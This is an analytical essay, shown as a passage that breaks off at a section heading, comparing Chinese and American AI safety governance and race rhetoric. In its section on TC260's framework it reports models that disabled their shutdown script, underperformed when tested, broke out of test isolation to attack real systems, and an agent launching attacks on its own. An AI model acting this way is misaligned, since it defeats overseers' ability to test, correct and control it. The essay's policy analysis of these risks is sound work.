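In July 2024 the third plenum of the 20th Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. The plenum did not say which dangers it meant, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appears. It is in a subsection on public security, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and a different section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the clause concerns large threats to public safety, comparable to epidemics and industrial disasters, rather than censorship.

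That counts against Daniel Remler's claim that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense", especially since it came from a plenum. But the follow-up was mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an opinion article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

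Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Four months later the State Council's AI+ opinions used almost the same list, and the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework used it again in September 2026. Officials had evidently received Xi's instruction, but repeating it doesn't show that anyone has built a working warning system.

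An expert committee of the science ministry used the wording on human control as early as 2021, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted it in 2023, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in the same speech he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The two goals are hard to reconcile because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

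Xi has heard from people who take extreme risks seriously. Gao Wen, whom Sheehan described in 2024 as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. He and his co-authors thought the result would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. But by 2024 Gao was describing human-level AI as a distant possibility, and he may have reassured officials by telling them so.

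### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. The first version came out in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. The CAC directed the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft the third version, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

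TC260's language about losing control of AI became steadily more concrete between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the committee would not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that first version of the framework to a "declaration" of goals and principles. In 2025 the committee added that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence might come before these behaviors, and it adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. By 2026 it was describing behavior that AI models had reportedly already shown.

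In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which SESEC (2025) reproduces in English, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding list in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also includes risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). This addition is better evidence of concern than repeated stock wording would be.

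The third version has separate categories for AI agents and robots. TC260 describes four kinds of agent failure. Someone may give an agent too many permissions or steal its identity. The agent may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may hijack its goal. Its tools may contain malicious code. Its memory may hold false or poisoned information, which the agent then uses in later decisions. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares TC260's remedies to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves risky actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

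TC260 cites industry reports of a model that edited or disabled the script meant to shut it down, and of others that deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and attacked real external systems to improve their test scores. It warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

Attackers can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, and defences built on fixed rules may fail against them. TC260 also describes an AI agent that has a legitimate task, decides by itself that an attack would help, and carries it out. In severe cases, TC260 writes, this could cause large cyber incidents without warning.

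**Self-improving systems.** In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance about self-accelerating AI. In the guiding principles, it also calls for actively studying common standards for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). This is an unusually direct use of the term in a Chinese official document, but TC260 only proposes studying such standards and does not set any.

In its safety framework, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first task", and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. It also lists other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework to demand faster domestic chip development.

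TC260 sorts risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades. This approach is sensible for products but works less well for the most worrying case, a powerful model that nobody outside the laboratory uses yet. Such a model would rank high on intelligence but might score low on the other two measures.

### Does the framework oblige anyone to act?

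The framework is not binding, at least not directly. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview, the law professor Wen Yuheng agrees that it is guidance rather than law, but he calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), described its contents as recommendations.

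Wen's point is plausible because the CAC has wide discretion. A company applying to register a chatbot has good reason to follow advice that the CAC supervised. That reason mostly disappears for a model the company keeps in its laboratory.

The regulators also lack some of the tests they need. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Without routine tests of those safeguards, regulators can't know whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

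Some outside testing exists. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Because companies choose whether to register, the assessments attract those that expect to do well.

The guidance on AI agents looks the most likely to become law. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the same Reuters report, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety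 group Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first in the world.

Companies must follow mandatory standards, so this one would be China's first binding rule aimed directly at AI escaping control. It might still focus on permissions and passwords. But on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems called for particular vigilance, which suggests that regulators are at least aware of the larger problem.

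### Why is there still no AI law?

China regulates AI through separate rules for technologies such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. A comprehensive law would be the obvious place to put duties on developers, whether or not they offer services to the public.

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer promise to advance legislation on AI's healthy development. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the best-known draft, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, as a suggestion, so it has no official standing. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Research comes before drafting, so a law is probably not close.

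One explanation for the delay in passing a broad AI law is that the leadership put growth first. Singer and Sheehan place the delay in what they call the "Catch-Up Era", after the release of ChatGPT. A broad law would have created uncertainty for every AI company when officials wanted investment.

Another explanation is that Chinese regulators prefer to learn from narrow rules, and the record supports this too. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which nobody could enforce, but they also created the registry that regulators later reused for chatbots. If the CAC had put everything into one law in 2022, that law would have contained more unenforceable provisions like that one and would have missed chatbots almost entirely.

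Growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have slowed the narrow rules too. Regulators introduced labelling, the data standard and the rules on human-like services within eleven months. Learning alone also doesn't easily explain why the State Council scheduled a law twice and then dropped it. The preference for narrow rules is probably older, and the economy removed the pressure to depart from it. Sheehan also points out that several parts of the state compete to lead on AI, which would make any law that picked a winner hard to pass.

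None of this suggests that Beijing shelved the law to avoid restricting catastrophic risks. But without the law, those risks are harder to regulate, because narrow rules are written for products that already exist.

### Has China stopped a model because it was dangerous?

No such case appears to be public. This is only moderate evidence that none has occurred, because regulators may have discouraged a release in private and outsiders might not hear about it.

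The nearest precedent is from 2023, when companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI. CNA cites this as proof that China can delay AI when officials think governance has not caught up. The delay is good evidence of the state's power over companies, but the rules were about content and data, and the chatbots did not pose a catastrophic risk.

A more relevant case is the commerce ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which Reuters reported on 7 July 2026. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted controls like those Washington had over Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Beijing worries that attackers could turn a powerful Chinese open model against China itself. According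 to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Safety was probably not the only motive, since a government that wants to keep an advantage would also worry about leaks.

Trivium also writes that no existing Chinese mechanism gives regulators a standard way to block a model before release or decide who may use it. This is consistent with the registration system, which covers services offered to the public in China. Its rules were not written for companies that upload model weights to foreign websites.

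Moonshot AI then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and led a widely watched ranking for web coding. In August, when nobody could withdraw the published weights, Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Commentators have predicted a Chinese clampdown on open models since early 2025, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued.

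Officials may have judged the danger of publishing weights to be small. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing them changes little. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run such a model on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

This argument is reasonable for hostile states but weaker for criminals. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes). Two high-end servers with eight AI chips each could hold that, and anyone can rent servers. A group that wanted help with one attack would not need to run the model at scale.

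Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Huang Li would go further and ban the release of model weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes in software. Cheung and Wang see growing support for a tiered system, and a state television commentary account was explaining the idea to the public by late July, but it has not reached legislation.

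### Control or safety?

Chinese regulators kept commercially important products off the market for months in 2023, and they still make companies pay for tests that foreign rivals avoid. China's defenders can fairly argue from this that the government is not indifferent to risk. The record suggests that Beijing will let some concerns slow its AI industry, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept the same delay to prevent a catastrophe.

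Critics are mostly right that the binding rules in force in October 2026 protect political control and leave catastrophic risk to voluntary measures. The exceptions are the rules on fraud, children and emotional dependence, which protect people rather than the Party. But critics are wrong when they infer that officials care only about political control. The plenum placed AI safety among public disasters rather than in its section on content, and TC260 has warned about loss of control three years in a row.

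China has moved more slowly on loss of control than on chatbots, which is harder to excuse. The CAC had binding rules for chatbots eight months after ChatGPT appeared. TC260 first described AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, and two years later the mandatory standard on agents was still being drafted. Now that TC260 has begun citing incidents, officials can less easily defend the delay by saying that chatbots were already reaching the public in 2023 while loss of control was hypothetical.

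Companies already put large sets of questions to their models before launch as part of registration. Regulators could easily add questions about pathogens, chemical weapons and hacking tools, and require models to refuse far more than 95% of them. This would add little to companies' costs and would not reduce AI adoption. It would deal with answers like the anthrax instructions, but it would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model or prevent people from stripping the safeguards from open weights. If regulators had rejected such an easy restraint, that would suggest that they tolerate the risk. They have not made the test a condition of registration, but there is no sign that they have considered and rejected it.

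The agent standard will be a better test than the framework of whether China's limits cover catastrophic risk, because its drafters have to decide what companies must do. It would put real limits on that risk if it covered models still inside the laboratory, required tests of whether they could attack other systems or evade shutdown, and blocked the release of those that failed. Requiring only that agents have identities and access logs would make them easier to investigate after an accident.

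## Does American talk of winning the AI race say the same thing?

The closest American match for "not developing is the greatest insecurity" comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 essay against regulating AI for safety that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. In both statements, falling behind is worse than anything the technology might do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 account of how race talk spread in the United States, quotes him along with many executives and officials who reason the same way.

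If the slogan shows that Beijing would accept a catastrophe, Andreessen's line should show that he would too. But he holds no public office, so comparing the two governments requires official American texts.

### What American officials have said

President Trump signed the first of these texts, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It is under two pages long and has no clause on accidents, misuse or loss of control. In it, Trump told developers to avoid only two faults, "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". He also told agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance.

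An entry in the OECD's policy database (2026) describes this order as a turn away from risk management. It also states that the order revoked Biden's order, but the legal database CounselStack shows that Trump had already revoked it in a separate order on 20 January.

Vice President JD Vance explained the thinking to other governments at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said conferences on new technology were usually "too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite. Restricting it now, he argued, would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. He later said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

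Vance even praised risk-taking, warning that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation deterred innovators "from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". No Chinese slogan is that explicit about risk. But he was almost certainly talking about business risk, as Liaoning's officials were when they promised "risk tolerance" to the managers of public investment funds. It would be unfair to quote either as proof that someone would accept mass death.

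Vance's speech also suggests a reason for his position other than risk tolerance. He said that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules were often those that already dominated the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit. Someone who thinks safety is a pretext will oppose safety rules even if they haven't accepted the risk. Much the same is true of Chinese officials who suspect that American warnings are meant to hold China back.

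Vance closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, according to the fuller but edited *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), which lmmx posted. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He thought that if the West held itself back, it would put at risk the whole project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He then added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

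Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025), which China did sign. The statement was not binding, so signing it committed China to little, but it would have committed the United States to little as well. American business welcomed the change of tone. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue.

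The fullest official statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. In the introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprints in *Noteworthy* (2025), officials predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and they compare the contest to the space race. In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump writes that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House's press release (2025).

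The introduction has only two sentences about danger. In them, officials promise to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", which they say will take "constant vigilance". Someone who read only the introduction would think the administration had hardly considered the dangers.

The body of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, however, concedes that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood", which makes the models hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does) and on controlling AI systems. It also calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for plans to respond when AI systems fail. This is more specific about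 mass harm than the AI+ opinions, which mention neither weapons nor loss of control.

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation during a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. His post uses "AI safety" to mean American leadership. The term is as ambiguous there as *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, even though English has a separate word for each.

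### Five pairs of statements

The table sets these texts beside Chinese statements of roughly the same kind. The unofficial pair is Andreessen and Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who regularly exchanges views with officials at the NDRC and other ministries. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to win foreign markets for Chinese AI.

| Kind of text | Speaker and date | Authority | Feared if development slows | Safety clause |
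|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leader | Xi Jinping, April 2025 | Remarks to the Politburo, which later documents repeat | Dependence on foreign technology | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| | Donald Trump, January 2025 | Executive order, binding on federal agencies | Loss of American leadership | None |
| Government policy statement | State Council Information Office, May 2025 | White paper, below a plenum decision | The "greatest insecurity" | A system to supervise and assess AI |
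| | White House, July 2025 | Action plan of recommendations to agencies | A rival sets standards and gains the economic and military benefits | "Constant vigilance", control research, weapons and cyber testing |
| Message to other governments | Foreign ministry, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | Blocs and barriers shut countries out of AI | Human control at all times, testing by level of risk |
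| | JD Vance, February 2025 | Summit speech | A promising technology paralysed | Safety still matters, but opportunity comes first |
| Minister | Chen Yixin, April 2026 | Article in the Party's theory journal | Foreign technological blockade | Assess and guard against frontier risks |
| | Scott Bessent, spring 2026 | Social media post | Another country sets the global standard | American standard-setting is itself the safety measure |
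| Unofficial essay | Di Dongsheng, September 2025 | Scholar's opinion | Markets in other countries lost to American AI | Institutions that adapt to AI's social shocks |
| | Marc Andreessen, 2023 | Investor's opinion | Chinese global dominance | Opposes safety regulation |

In four of the five pairs, the Chinese speaker gives more room to safety. The exception is the American action plan, which names particular dangers and the agencies that should study them. These words alone don't show that Washington tolerates more risk, because Chinese drafters have to copy the security half of the formula too. Their safety clauses are therefore as weak a sign of caution as the slogan is of recklessness.

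Five pairs chosen by hand can also mislead. For a more systematic comparison, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, analysed more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages, using the same categories of risks and governance approaches for both. It found moderate to strong overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. This makes it harder to argue that one country has noticed AI's dangers and the other hasn't. But counting shared concerns doesn't measure how much either government would give up to address them, and unreliability is a less serious concern than the loss of human control.

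### How the race story spread

Americans began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-authored the research behind a Transformer article on what happened next, has called the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

Companies soon used the story of a race with China to seek government money and argue against regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors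 get ahead. The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years.

Under Biden, talk of winning the AI race shifted from markets and weapons to AGI. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the United States wasn't ready for Chinese competition. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared, some officials adopted three beliefs that together make almost any delay look disastrous: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would have a lasting and decisive advantage.

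Biden's officials had cited the AI race to justify withholding chips from China. The Trump administration kept the language of a race but reversed much of Biden's policy, and cited the race as a reason to sell chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that Chinese AI on American chips was better than China building its own. The Party's formula is just as flexible, so in both countries an observer can learn more from the policy than from the phrase used to justify it.

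The evidence that interested parties promoted the race is strong:

- In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen's firm paid for it.
- In its comments on the action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every item it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.
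- The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025, while its chief executive argued against state AI laws.
- Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain "AI superiority".

The White House also launched its action plan at an event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Sacks co-hosts the podcast.

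None of this shows that the race is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere, and The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. One of those observers worked for Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, so he was not a neutral judge. But the critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also paid for some of the think-tank work behind Biden's chip controls.

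Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, but both say their policy would help America win. That would be strange if the argument had been invented to serve one commercial interest. More likely, lobbyists found that it worked and attached it to whatever they wanted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it passed.

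People who want a contract have a reason to talk about winning the AI race, so their talk is weak evidence of how much risk American officials will tolerate. Similarly, a Chinese mayor who repeats the slogan may be trying to get a data centre.

### Winning and falling behind

Although the two doctrines are similar, success means something different in each. American officials who talk about dominance want the United States to be ahead of everyone else, while the Chinese slogan is about China's own development, which can succeed even if the United States stays ahead.

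This difference affects whether a joint slowdown looks possible. If two countries in a race agree to pause and the gap between them stays the same, the leader keeps its lead but gives up the chance to widen it, and it has to trust the other side to keep its promise. A government that mainly fears stagnation might accept limits on frontier models if factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing ones. On that reasoning, the Chinese doctrine leaves more room than the American one for limits on the most dangerous work, although the slogan doesn't commit Beijing to accepting them.

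The contrast between American and Chinese rhetoric is less clear than it sounds. The introduction to the American action plan doesn't name China, though later passages call for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads the policy as a race with China. Language of rivalry is also common in Chinese texts, including Chen's article and even the AI Safety Governance Framework.

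Some Chinese statements openly call for leading the world, and the 2017 plan is the official example. Di goes further. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality and compares giving away open models to Mao's strategy of taking the countryside before the cities. David Sacks has nearly the same goal for American AI. Di isn't an official and his essay isn't policy, but it shows that a well-connected Chinese scholar can want dominance without borrowing the idea from Silicon Valley.

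Di expects less from AI. He mocks Americans for treating large models like Daoist adepts who will suddenly achieve enlightenment and become gods. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who improves slowly at particular trades. He suspects that AI will keep approaching superintelligence without ever reaching it. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence.

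Sheehan draws a similar contrast in the interviews that Thompson collected. He argues that Americans judge every AI development by whether it suggests AGI is near, while Xi sees AI as something that helps many industries. He thinks China's leaders now care more about AI than any other technology, but that they approach new evidence without a settled view of where AI is heading. Sheehan also says Bessent fears that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear defences and leave the country permanently subordinate. He reports that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe.

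The documents partly support the contrast. The AI+ opinions don't mention AGI, and the 15th Five-Year Plan only proposes to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. The American plan, by comparison, calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world".

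But the two policies have moved closer together. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI a harmful distraction. In a passage that closely resembles the AI+ opinions, the American plan says the real bottleneck is slow adoption in sectors such as health care, and calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. In China, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI, and other companies have told investors they are pursuing recursive self-improvement. The old picture of America chasing superintelligence while China automates factories fits Silicon Valley and the Chinese government better than it fits either country as a whole.

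American and Chinese AI companies still differ in funding. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If the most dangerous systems are also the most expensive, American companies are more likely to build them first, regardless of stated intentions.

### A speech and a formula

American politicians choose their words more freely than Chinese policy drafters do. Vance could have praised AI and promised to keep it safe, as many politicians do, but he chose to mock hand-wringing about safety. His words are therefore better evidence of his own priorities than the slogan is of any particular Chinese official's.

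American statements about winning the AI race are weaker evidence of national policy than the Chinese Communist Party's formula, because US policy can change with the president. Biden signed an order on safe AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it 15 months later. The Party has kept its formula of coordinating development and security in its economic plans since 2020 and adopted it again for the plan that runs to 2030. Beijing will probably still be using that formula in 2029, but a speech in Paris is weak evidence of what Washington will tolerate by then.

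American politicians also contradict one another in public. While Vance and Rubio were promising to win the AI race, Californian legislators were writing rules on catastrophic AI risk. Chinese scholars such as Jie and Zhang Ming also disagree about how to balance growth and security, but no provincial leader could openly base a policy on the view that Beijing is wrong to put development first.

Each country's talk also affects the safety debate in the other. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when Washington published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American lobbyists likewise cite Chinese ambition to oppose American safety bills. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the two sides could end up in a race neither needed because each believed the other was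 already racing.

### The rules behind the words

The federal government relies mostly on AI developers' cooperation. Its main body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under the action plan, CAISI is to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, so a company has to agree. The plan also leaves whether to publish a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer". Officials wanted to review investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to see whether they burdened AI innovation.

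The one firm exception is the plan's requirement that institutions receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The drafters wanted this enforced and said voluntary promises weren't enough. The requirement directly addresses a catastrophic risk by making it harder to build a pathogen that an AI model has helped design.

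Chinese companies can't opt out of their country's registration system, which tests models mainly for forbidden speech. The American tests cover weapons and hacking, but they are voluntary. Washington also cares about political content. It wants to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias" and has asked CAISI to check Chinese models for the Party's talking points. An American company that fails Washington's standard loses a government customer, while a Chinese company that fails China's tests can't offer its model to the public.

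The most telling federal decision may be Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Biden's order had used emergency industrial powers to make companies training the largest models report their safety test results to the government. The dangers it listed were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control through deception. In an order three days after the revocation, Trump described such policies as barriers to innovation.

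This decision in Washington comes close to the kind of evidence that would support a charge of recklessness. No Chinese decision on the public record comes as close, because the duties the CAC dropped in 2023 were not aimed at mass harm.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Biden's rule required companies to report what they found but not to fix it. The new administration distrusted the people who had raised the alarm, and may have thought the danger was exaggerated. Six months later it brought back testing for the same weapons and cyber risks on a voluntary basis, which it would have had no reason to do if it had simply decided to accept those risks.

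The states have gone further than Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally.

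That last duty covers models that developers never release, which China's rules do not cover. Many of the leading American developers are based in California, so the state's law applies to much of frontier AI development.

SB 53 is still a modest law. California cannot use it to stop a release, it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has dealt with a more immediate harm by banning AI therapy without a licensed professional, and China's rules on companion chatbots address a similar concern.

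The race argument threatens these laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 and dropped it. The administration then proposed in its action plan to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to get a similar effect another way. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

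American rules are therefore more cautious than American speeches, at least at the state level, and they address catastrophic risk more directly than any binding Chinese rule does. Chinese speeches are more cautious about catastrophic risk than Chinese rules are. The United States looks more reckless if we compare rhetoric, but China probably does if we compare the laws in force. China still has the stronger means of enforcement, because the CAC can keep a product off the market, while California can only impose fines.

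### How far the mirror argument goes

The mirror argument is that anyone who treats the Chinese slogan as proof of recklessness has to treat American race talk the same way. This works well against the claim that such language shows which country's speakers accept more catastrophic risk. It can't show that if speakers in either country would praise speed whether or not they accepted the risk. The argument also supports a high estimate of how often a cautious government would use such language, the disputed number in the likelihood-ratio test.

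But someone who judges both governments by the same standard could conclude either that neither set of words proves much or that both governments are reckless. The mirror argument doesn't rule out the second conclusion. When Chinese commentators answer criticism by pointing to Vance, or Americans answer it by pointing to Xi, they show only that the criticism should extend to the other government too.

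A better defense of the recklessness claim is that similar words have different effects in different political systems. If Drexel and Kelley are right about how the two countries respond to disasters, an overconfident speech does less harm in Washington than in Beijing, because courts, reporters and state legislatures can correct it. The history of SB 53 partly supports them. But this argument is about institutions and doesn't use the slogan as evidence. It also assumes that the first disaster would leave time for a correction, and a catastrophe might not.

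The same talk of winning may also be more dangerous coming from the country with the stronger models. Suppose that each generation of models beyond some level of capability carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that both governments are equally willing to accept that risk. If American companies have built five such generations and Chinese companies two, the Americans would have exposed the world to a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, more than twice the Chinese total of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

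America's AI Action Plan accepts the premise of this calculation. It says that because America leads, the risks in its frontier models are likely to be a "preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. The plan gives this as a reason to test American models, and it is a good one. America's lead also means that Washington has to decide what to do about each new danger before Beijing does, often without anyone else's experience to draw on.

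The lead doesn't show which country is more dangerous overall. A follower may reach the same capabilities with fewer safeguards, and Chinese companies publish model weights that nobody can take back. In the example, if careless copying raised the risk of each Chinese generation to 3%, two generations would carry a total risk of about 5.9%, more than the five American generations. The example does show that an analyst can't judge how dangerous a country is from its slogans alone, even sincere ones, because the danger also depends on what its companies can build and how carefully they build it.

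## How did each government respond when AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies backed a slowdown in AI development. The American and Chinese governments both responded within days, and neither agreed. Their responses are more useful evidence than slogans because officials were answering a specific proposal about a specific danger. But the proposal also called for holding China back, which gave Beijing a reason to attack it regardless of how Beijing viewed AI risk.

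### What Amodei proposed

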